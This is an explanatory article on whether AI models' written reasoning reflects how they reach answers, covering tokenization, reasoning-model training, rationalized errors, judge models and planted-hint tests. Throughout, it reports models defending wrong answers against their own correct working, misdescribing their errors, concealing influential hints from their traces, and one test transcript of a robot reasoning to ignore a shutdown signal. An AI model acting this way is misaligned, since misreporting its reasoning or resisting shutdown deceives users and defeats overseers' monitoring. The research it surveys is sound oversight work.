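# When an AI model's shown reasoning defends a wrong answer

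## How language models write out their work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, as a pupil shows working in a mathematics exam. Sometimes the steps contradict the answer, but the model still presents the answer as correct.

In 2024, a user of OpenAI's developer forum posted an example in a thread called *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, where posters had been reporting that ChatGPT found only two r's. The user told GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to spell the word letter by letter, add one to a counter at every r, and show the count at each letter. GPT-4o kept the tally correctly. The count was 0 after s and t, rose to 1 at the first r, stayed there through a, w, b and e, then rose to 2 and to 3. But underneath, GPT-4o wrote that the final count of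 3 was "incorrect based on the expected number" of r's, and gave the 2 from an "earlier method" as the correct result. When the user asked for a check, GPT-4o listed the letters again, numbered the three r's, and wrote that 3 was correct and the earlier 2 was a mistake.

This is a single conversation that a user chose to post on a forum, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Other posters in the thread got different results. One asked ChatGPT to cut the word in half and count the r's in each part, and got 3. Another typed the misspelling "strawbery", which has two r's, and was told it has one. The transcript is useful because it is short and simple enough for anyone to check every line and find the error.

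### Tokens and generation

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each chunk with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of individual letters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts don't always fall between the meaningful parts of a word. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717. The three r's are inside two of those chunks, which is part of why a model can have trouble with the easy task of counting them.

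The model turns each token number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer working on the output of the one before and mixing information from earlier tokens into later ones. In another example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Researchers call the numbers that the layers compute activations. The last stage, the readout, turns the final activations into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

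So each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own output. The input for the sentence after the tally of r's included the tally, the user's instruction and the rest of the earlier conversation. A model of this kind also can't erase what it has written. Once it has written a number, it can change course only by contradicting that number later in the text.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly, often with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the activations, such as the number of r's in a word. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding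 AI from the Inside* that establishing this requires intervening on the activations.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes in words before its final answer. The term comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems before a new question and wrote out the working for each one. In one solved problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working shows that two cans of three make six, and five and six make eleven. The new question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

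The gains were large on harder problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%. But Wei and colleagues saw an improvement only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and did worse than when they wrote no steps.

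A model writes in one direction, so reasoning steps can affect an answer only if they come before it. Wei and colleagues noted, when they chose the name "chain of thought", that explanations in earlier work typically came after the answer. They also tried putting the chain of thought after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as without any steps.

Wei and colleagues also thought the steps were useful for more than improving accuracy. They wrote that a chain of thought provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" because it suggests how the model might have reached its answer and where the reasoning went wrong. They added that how to fully account for the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

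### Reasoning models

GPT-4o wrote out its tally because a user asked for one. A reasoning model writes out its work without being asked, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one such training process in detail, beginning with an experimental model called R1-Zero.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score combined two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right, which a program could check by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek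 deliberately did not constrain what the reasoning contained.

For each question the model produced 16 outputs, and the program compared each output's reward *r*ᵢ with those of the whole group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result, *A*ᵢ, is called the advantage. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 outputs follow the format and four are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output, reasoning and answer together, so a chain of thought with a mistake in the middle gets the same reward as a flawless one if both end on the right answer. A flawless count followed by the wrong total gets no reward for accuracy.

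On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check earlier steps and try again with other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became frequent, though the model had not been instructed to make any of these changes.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and could mix English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several training stages. It started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. It then added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss in performance to make the reasoning more readable. Later it added a reward for helpfulness, based only on the final response, and one for harmlessness, based on both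 the reasoning and the response. Any resemblance between R1's reasoning and a person thinking aloud is partly a result of this training. Such resemblance is common in reasoning models, and developers present the visible steps to users as a form of transparency. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating these steps as thoughts, criticizes that practice.

### Traces, summaries and explanations

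The trace is the chain of thought as a reader sees it. It may be complete, or it may be a summary that the provider shows instead, and the difference matters. An overseer is a person or a second model that reads a trace to decide whether to trust the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank the material an overseer might use by how close it is to the model's computation: activations, then the complete trace, then a processed version of the trace, and finally an explanation written for the user. Each step down the list can lose information or add distortion.

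Anyone who runs a model with openly available weights can usually read the complete trace, as with R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should pass the reasoning along. Developers see less of the reasoning from the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's current developer guide says a chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, but OpenAI does not release the text and instead provides a summary on request. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models. A different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is also hidden unless the developer turns it on.

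According to Anthropic, summarization preserves the key ideas of the reasoning. Li and colleagues say it may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning more coherent than the original. For example, a summary of GPT-4o's reply in the strawberry transcript might read, "Counted the letters one by one, compared the result with an earlier count, and settled on 2." Every clause would be true, but the summary would omit the 3 that appeared in the reply.

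When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates new text that continues the conversation, not a record made at the time. When the user with the strawberry tally asked, GPT-4o replied that its training data was not to blame and that it had made "a human-like error" by recalling or assuming a number without counting the letters. But it had counted the letters correctly in that same conversation and then rejected the result. Another poster who asked ChatGPT for possible causes got a list that included having "quickly glanced at the word", though the model receives token numbers and can't look at a word.

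By default, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.6 kept the questions and answers from earlier turns of a conversation but not the reasoning. When asked to explain its previous answer, such a model wrote the explanation without access to its earlier chain of thought. GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Their explanation is still a new text, but they can draw on that reasoning when writing it.

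A model can also describe a method instead of showing its work. The user from the strawberry example later gave GPT-4o a jumble of 26 letters and asked it to count each letter and show its work line by line. GPT-4o replied with five correct totals and a statement that a loop had gone through the string and counted each letter, but it showed no lines of work. A reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether any loop ran.

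### Why people read working as a check

People learn at school to treat working as evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares chain of thought to a teacher's demand that pupils show how they reached an answer as well as the answer itself. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2024) for a mathematics paper in the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at about 16, gives method marks for a correct method that could lead to a correct answer and accuracy marks for results that follow from a correct method. It also gives follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier mistake.

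Suppose a pupil does the cafeteria problem and writes 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10. The answer is wrong, but the working shows where the error is and that the pupil knew what to do. A bare 10 would show neither. In its marking instructions for a Scottish mathematics paper, SQA (2026) tells examiners to check all working carefully and warns that even a correct answer does not necessarily earn full marks. In questions that begin "Show that…", the paper prints the result and the candidate has to reach it. Unless the detailed instructions allow it, a candidate who makes an error on the way cannot get the last mark by following through from that error. This rule makes sense because a candidate who has been given the result can write it as the last line whether or not the lines above lead there.

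Readers treat a model's trace in much the same way. Li and colleagues say people commonly assume that a visible trace makes a model's behaviour easier to monitor. Three things have to be true for the trace to work as a check on the answer the way a script does.

Someone who reads a model's reasoning trace assumes that the written steps produced the answer, so that different steps would have led to a different answer. In the same way, an examiner assumes that a pupil got 10 by adding 6 to 4, rather than by writing 10 first and filling in the sums above it.

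If the answer were wrong, the trace would show a false statement, a missing case or a conclusion that does not follow, just as the pupil's script shows the error 23 − 20 = 4.

To catch an error in a model's written reasoning, a reader has to reach the faulty line, know enough to recognize the error, and count it against the answer instead of reading on.

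## What counts as rationalizing an error

An examiner can mark a pupil's method and answer separately because one may be right and the other wrong. Judging a model's response requires finer distinctions, between four properties that people often confuse: whether the answer is correct, whether each step is valid, whether the trace supports the answer, and whether the trace is faithful.

A step is valid if it follows from the question, the facts stated in the trace and the steps before it. A trace supports an answer if someone following its steps would reach that answer. A trace is faithful to the extent that its steps reflect the process that produced the answer. Each of the four properties can fail while the other three hold.

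### Four separate failures

Suppose a user asks how many days there were in 1900. A model writes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year and that 1900 is divisible by 4, and it answers 366. This answer follows from the two statements, and the model may really have reached it that way. But the answer is wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two 6s and answer 1/4. The answer is correct, but the step is invalid because the same method would incorrectly simplify 13/34 to 1/4.

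Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write that it isn't Sydney, that it is either Melbourne or Canberra, and that Canberra is a guess. The answer is right, no step is faulty, and the trace describes the guess accurately. But the trace gives no reason to choose Canberra over Melbourne, so it doesn't support the answer.

Now suppose a user's message includes a note that 17 × 24 is 408. The model copies 408 from the note, but writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. A reader would find nothing wrong, because only faithfulness has failed. Researchers have to experiment on the model to detect such a failure, for example by altering the steps to see whether the answer changes.

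Researchers don't use these words consistently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) counts a trace as faithful if it is a "coherent and logically supportive justification" for the answer, correct or not. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, also define faithfulness by whether the trace supports its answer. The trace with the copied 408 would count as faithful under both definitions because it supports its answer.

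### Wrong answers with a defence

A rationalized error is a wrong answer defended by reasoning that either does not support it or reaches it only through a plainly invalid step. In the strawberry reply, for example, GPT-4o defended its answer of 2 by dismissing its own count of 3 because it differed from an expected number, which is not a valid reason to reject a correct count.

This definition applies to the text alone, so a reader can use it without knowing what happened inside the model. Post-hoc rationalization, by contrast, is reasoning composed to justify an answer the model had already settled on, so calling reasoning post-hoc is a claim about the order of events in the model's computation. The multiplication that supports the copied 408 is a post-hoc rationalization of a correct answer. GPT-4o's 2 is a rationalized error whether the model settled on 2 before it began to count or made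 its mistake at the end.

The pupil who wrote 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 10 made an honest slip and reasoned consistently from it, so the working supports the 10. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, call this pattern Confidence Snowballing, in which one early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning. The pupil's subtraction is also invalid, so the definition needs the word "plainly". When the pupil subtracted, nothing in the working pointed to another answer, and the next line would have used whatever number came out. GPT-4o, by contrast, had already counted to 3 and had to discard that result to reach 2. The clearest kind of plainly invalid move overrides what the trace has already established, without a reason that could justify it.

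*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures. A model solved 2z − 15 = 7 and got z = 11. It noted that 11 was not among the answer choices, wrote "Let's recheck", and then stated that the correct value was 12, with no new working. But 12 doesn't satisfy the equation, since 2 × 12 − 15 = 9. This is a rationalized error if 12 was the wrong choice, but a correct answer with bad working if the model had set up the wrong equation and 12 was the right choice.

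Another example in *AutoRubric* is certainly of the latter kind. The question was how many rhombuses with sides of 0.4 units make up a folding door 8.0 units wide. The model divided and got 20, halved that to 10 for a bad reason, added 1 to make 11, and then wrote that "upon revising the structure" the number should be 20. The answer is correct, so there is no error to rationalize, but the working is no better than GPT-4o's. Oladri and colleagues use a broader category, Hollow Convergence, for correct answers whose working is incomplete or impossible to verify. They report rates of 16% to 32% across four benchmarks for five small models at full numerical precision. On GSM8K, where a model can hardly avoid writing out the arithmetic, the rates were between 0.4% and 2.6%.

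A trace may also omit something that influenced the answer. For example, a user might say the answer is probably 10, and that remark might lead the model to answer 10. A trace that doesn't mention the remark is faulty, even if its working supports the answer.

A rationalized error is not necessarily a lie. Lying means saying something you don't believe in order to mislead, and a contradiction in the text is not enough to establish either the belief or the intent. Santano (2026) lists confusion, post-hoc rationalization and strategic behaviour as possible causes of a mismatch between reasoning and answer in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, and instructs the judge model not to make claims about what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

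A definition based on the text alone can miss cases where a model states a false premise to support a wrong answer it was already pushed towards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) sorts traces by whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. It calls a trace non-entailment if the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, and confabulation if the conclusion follows from a false premise. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a statement about sport was plausible. The researchers altered its activations to push it towards "yes", the wrong answer, and the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, from which the wrong answer followed. Under the text-only definition, non-entailment in defence of a wrong answer is a rationalized error, but this confabulation looks like an ordinary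 factual mistake, because a reader who accepted the premise would arrive at the same answer.

### A mismatch without a defence

Sometimes a model's steps lead to one answer and the model gives another. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with an invented case. To solve 3(x − 2) = 24, the model's trace shows it dividing both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adding 2 to get x = 10, but the model returns 8 as its answer.

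Yu and colleagues ask the reader to assume that the model copied the intermediate value by mistake. But the text would look the same if the model had been biased towards 8 from the start and its working had not affected the answer. The trace contains no explicit argument for 8, though one could say that putting the working above the answer presents the working as a justification, as in a pupil's exam script.

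A real case from *AutoRubric* falls between a slip and a rationalization. A model measuring a line against a ruler wrote that the line ended between the 5 cm and 6 cm marks, closer to 5, and was approximately 5 cm long. Its next sentence began "Given these observations" and gave the length as about 4 cm to the nearest centimetre. This might still be a slip, but that opening presents 4 cm as following from the earlier steps.

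It seems best to keep the term "rationalized error" for responses that contain a claim of that kind, and to treat the bare 8 as an unsupported wrong answer whose cause is unknown. Researchers who count mismatches generally don't make this distinction, so their figures include slips in writing the answer down.

### Types of inconsistency

Santano's method is meant for transcripts of AI safety evaluations, where researchers often treat a model's reasoning as evidence of how it deliberates. A judge model reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, runs checks in a fixed order, and assigns the first label that fits.

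The judge first sets aside transcripts with no answer, then checks the rest for six problems in this order. Absent reasoning is text that doesn't engage with the question at all. Contradictory reasoning has steps that support incompatible conclusions before the answer appears. Apparent confusion is incoherent reasoning without an outright contradiction. In a reasoning reversal, the steps reach a clear conclusion, but the answer is a different one. In reasoning abandonment, the steps raise specific considerations that the answer doesn't account for. Perfunctory reasoning is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. The judge labels a transcript consistent if it has none of these problems.

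Under these rules, the strawberry reply would probably count as contradictory reasoning, because the count of 3 and the argument against it both come before the final answer. The 8 given without explanation would be a reversal. Neither label depends on whether the answer is wrong, and many of the questions in these evaluations have no single right answer.

To test the method, Santano built a benchmark of 60 transcripts from real outputs of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and edited some of them to introduce a particular fault. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages. Santano replaced the answer with "I must shut down now", which makes the transcript a reversal. Another is an example of perfunctory reasoning, because the reasoning only restates the task in one sentence and the answer is an eight-part conference plan.

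Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three judge models that Santano tried, had an overall precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. Precision is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Recall was 75% for reversals, 62% for abandonment and 83% for perfunctory reasoning. The judge did not correctly label any of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, so its count of such transcripts would mean very little. It may still have avoided labeling those five consistent, since 94% of the transcripts it called consistent really were.

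Santano then applied the judge to unedited transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The rate of inconsistency ranged from 0% to 26% across models and evaluations. On open-ended moral questions, it was about 1% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% for gpt-oss. On multiple-choice questions about which stage of the model's own development a text came from, it was 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss.

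Most of the flagged cases were perfunctory or absent reasoning, so these numbers aren't rates of contradiction. The 26% comes largely from perfunctory reasoning in Gemini's traces, but Google supplies those only as summaries, and the original reasoning may have been fuller. One of DeepSeek's flagged transcripts had an empty reasoning field. Reversals and contradictions were less common, though Santano gives a clear example from Gemini. The question showed a software build file and asked which stage it came from. In the summarized reasoning, Gemini leaned towards pretraining at first, then concluded that the question pointed to an evaluation, but it still answered pretraining.

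### Correct or incorrect, supported or unsupported

*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into four groups according to whether the answer is correct and whether the trace supports it. Rationalized errors should turn up mainly among the incorrect, unsupported responses. If a model makes a genuine mistake and reasons consistently from it to a wrong answer, the response is incorrect but supported.

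Researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions in six languages, on history, government and other subjects that depend mostly on factual recall, and collected about 65,000 reasoning traces. They translated the non-English traces into English, removed each trace's final answer, and had a judge model, Llama-4-Scout, infer which option the remaining reasoning favoured. If the inferred option differed from the answer the original model gave, the trace counted as unsupported. The judge could also find a trace inconclusive.

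For Llama-3.3-70B, one of the six models, the published rates work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | English | Korean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, supported | 870 | 719 |
| Correct, unsupported | 16 | 70 |
| Incorrect, supported | 102 | 164 |
| Incorrect, unsupported | 12 | 47 |

In English, about nine in ten of this model's wrong answers came with a trace that led to them. That makes sense for questions of fact, because a model that misremembers a date can still reason correctly from it. Across the six models, the share of wrong answers that the trace didn't support ranged from 3% to 13% in English and from 18% to 28% in Korean. For correct answers, it ranged from 0.6% to 2% in English and from 6% to 9% in Korean. So wrong answers were several times more likely than correct ones to lack support, at least in English.

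The judge's errors complicate this. Two human annotators picked the same option for 80% of the traces they both read, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge matched them on only 15 of the 24 traces where they agreed with each other. Those traces were probably harder than average, since a judge that misread a third of ordinary traces could hardly have matched the models' answers 97% of the time in English. Still, a judge that misread one trace in 50 could account for much of the remaining 3%.

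One example printed in the paper appears to be such an error. In the trace, the model considers four statements about population growth, rejects A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and explicitly selects D. The judge's verdict was A, although its explanation fits D. The judge may also err more systematically, because it sees the question. If it can answer the question correctly, it may read the correct answer into an unclear trace. This would make wrong answers seem less supported by their traces than they are, and correct answers more supported.

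### Asking for the answer again

Yu and colleagues have the original model read the reasoning, in a method called re-elicitation. They keep the question and the finished reasoning, remove the answer, and add a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "The final answer is". The model completes the sentence in at most 16 tokens, choosing the most probable token each time.

In their invented example, the model now gives 10. A program compares that with the original 8 and records a disagreement. A small statistical model then combines this result with the token probabilities of the new answer and the original response to score how likely the original answer is to be correct. Yu and colleagues suggest illustrative scores of 0.08 for the response that returned 8 and 0.94 for an identical trace that returned 10.

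They tested six models on five mathematics benchmarks and had each model answer again from the same reasoning. The new answer matched the original 87.6% of the time when the original was correct, but only 24.7% of the time when it was wrong.

That is far more than the share of wrong answers that Ovalle and colleagues found to be unsupported, but the two figures measure different things. A mathematics problem has many possible answers instead of four, and a long trace without a settled result can easily lead to a different number each time. The model can also see the question during re-elicitation, so it may partly solve the problem again.

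Control experiments show how much the trace matters. Yu and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Re-elicitation reached 0.834 with the proper trace, 0.734 with the question alone, and 0.681 with a mismatched trace. The trace adds information, but much of the signal is available without it. The full method, which also uses the token probabilities of the original response, reached 0.894, slightly better than the 0.878 from generating eight complete responses and measuring how often they agreed.

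So re-elicitation is useful for warning that an answer may be wrong, but less suited to finding rationalized errors. The strawberry reply ends by endorsing 2, and a model asked to finish from that text would probably write 2 again. A judge reading the reply without its last line might also infer 2. Both methods can detect the error when a model derives 10 and returns 8, but they may miss it when a model derives 3 and then argues against it. Yu and colleagues also caution that re-elicitation does not show that the visible trace caused the answer.

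### How far judge models err

Judges do best when they only have to compare two results. In *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), the judge extracts the conclusion that the reasoning implies, then the final answer, replacing an option letter with the option's content where possible. It compares the two, ignoring differences such as a missing unit, and abstains if there is no valid answer. In *AutoRubric*, Jia and colleagues checked 100 verdicts of a similar judge by hand and found precision above 90% and recall above 85%.

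*Prioritizing the Best* measures how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree when it answers questions about images. Before further training, which can raise or lower these rates, the mismatch rate was 5.9% on multiple-choice questions and 1.8% on open-ended ones. In multiple-choice mismatches, the reasoning typically reached the content of one option, but the model answered with the letter of another. In open-ended mismatches, the model tended to derive one result and then give a different number without deriving it.

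The judge's mistakes followed two patterns. If the options appeared only in the image, the judge could not match a letter to its content and reported a false mismatch. When a response gave a provisional answer and then switched to another with a brief correction, people usually took the later answer as the model's real conclusion, but the judge sometimes used the earlier one. This is a serious weakness here because a brief late correction may be a genuine repair or a rationalization, and only the reason given for it distinguishes the two.

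Judging whether the steps are valid usually takes more ability than judging a final answer, because the judge has to verify many intermediate steps, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). Mittal and Arike measured the difficulty with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical one. When shown only that step and the ones before it, GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the bad steps, o4-mini 92% and DeepSeek-V3.1 95%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 30% of the sound steps, compared with 10% to 11% for the other two.

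False alarms became much more common when the judges had to search a whole solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the untouched ones. They identified the exact step in only 56% to 68% of cases. If 100 out of 1,000 solutions contained a bad step, o4-mini, which had the fewest false alarms, would flag about 94 of the bad solutions and 364 of the 900 good ones, so roughly four in five of its alarms would be false.

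Missing steps caused the opposite problem. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the steps deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. Such a judge would accept many traces that jump to their answer.

A judge model can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at detecting when a trace admits to using a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports on a judge that agreed with human annotators on this task 80% of the time, but had only 36% precision and 31% recall. These figures imply that only about 15% of the traces contained an admission, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right more often. GPT-4o, another judge, had 87% accuracy and 80% precision on the same traces.

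Judge models agree least on a distinction that the definition of a rationalized error relies on, between wrong answers that come from an early slip followed consistently and those that come from an unjustified leap. Oladri and colleagues had two people sort 300 outputs into their categories, and the two agreed on 93% of them (kappa 0.91). All 21 disagreements were about whether the working behind a correct answer was complete, so none involved this distinction. Oladri and colleagues also compared two judge models on 600 other outputs. The models agreed on 81% of the unjustified leaps but on none of the 36 outputs in the category for an early slip followed consistently.

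## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Comparing a trace with its answer can't show whether the steps produced the answer, because a model can copy the answer 408 and then write a correct multiplication to justify it. To find out, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, cut short or corrupt the steps, or ask two questions whose correct answers must be opposite.

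*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes what these tests have in common. In a faithful response, the relevant information passes from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A (P → C → A). A response is unfaithful if some of that information goes straight from the prompt to the answer (P → A). One way to look for this shortcut is to estimate the conditional mutual information *I*(P; A | C), which is how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the reasoning. A value near zero means that the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. But this shows only that the reasoning could determine the answer. The multiplication ends in 408, so it would pass this test even though the model copied the number.

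### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a hint to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user or a set of solved examples in which the answer was always A. They counted a trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace didn't mention it.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with a simplified case. A model has to say whether 3! is (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a hint, it multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and chooses B. When the user suggests A, it writes that 3! = 3 and chooses A. The reasoning in the second response supports its answer, and a reader who saw only that response would take the false statement for an ordinary mistake. The reader has to compare the two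 responses to see the user's influence.

Failing a hint test is fairly direct evidence that the trace left out a cause of the answer. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect, and passing is evidence only about the influence the researchers planted. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognize the planted feature, in which case we could hardly expect the trace to mention it.

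Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young also reports that models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their traces in under 2% of cases.

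### Hint tests on newer models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3.5-27B, on 498 questions. There were six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. Five used added text to present that option as a Stanford professor's preference, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the entry in a metadata tag marked as the answer key, the answer an automated grader expected, or an answer obtained through unauthorized access to the key. The sixth added no text but moved the wrong option to position A.

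Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used per token explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from an unauthorized answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

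These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also searched the traces for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three judge models. The average under this combined method was 82.6%. The figure for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because the word search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified traces by whether the reasoning depended on it. The word search would count a trace that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for the same answer, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not.

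The comparison with Chen and colleagues is also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in theirs, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model's provider may have updated it. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed through ordinary variation, leaving the model no influence from the hint to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design, with wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

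Where a model acknowledges the hint matters as much as how often it does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched much the same responses for keywords related to the hint. These appeared in both the trace and the final response in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the response in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The most extreme case was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its traces contained such words 93% of the time but its final responses never did, so a reader who saw only the response would have had no warning. The search was crude, since its keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a trace that doesn't mention a hint.

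Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from tests of 11 models in December 2025. Responses mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials, with 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mehta counted all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. Leaving out a hint that didn't influence the answer isn't unfaithful, so these figures are not rates of unfaithfulness and can't be compared with Young's.

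When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. The hint was still in the conversation at that point, so a model could find it then even if it had played no part in the original answer. The replies therefore don't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. An instruction to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgement to 100%, but also produced apparent reports in 68.2% of trials that contained no hint. Some of those may have been miscounted, because the program that detected reports looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could count a statement that there were no hints.

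Hint tests may also be becoming less useful for some models. A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, quotes Anthropic documents saying that tests like those of Chen and colleagues relied on subtle misbehaviour that the company no longer regularly sees in recent models. In the post's own experiments, Claude models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong.

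Researchers also dispute what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can leave out a hint because it is incomplete, as any short explanation is, without misrepresenting the reasoning. The researchers tested this by sampling many traces for the same question and measuring how the chance that at least one mentioned the hint grew with the number of samples. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the chance for the small model gemma-3-4b-it approached 90% with 16 samples. Extra samples hardly raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. Incompleteness therefore plausibly explains the omission of only some hints. Even in those cases, an overseer usually has only one trace to read, and it may not mention the hint.

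A trace that omits something that influenced the answer does not prove that the model settled its answer first and wrote the trace afterwards. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a patient's sex influenced diagnoses without appearing in the traces, even in cases where the model could not reach the diagnosis without a trace.

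### Cutting short or corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's written reasoning, whereas a hint test changes the question. The model, an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters, wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering. They collected 100 reasoning traces for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

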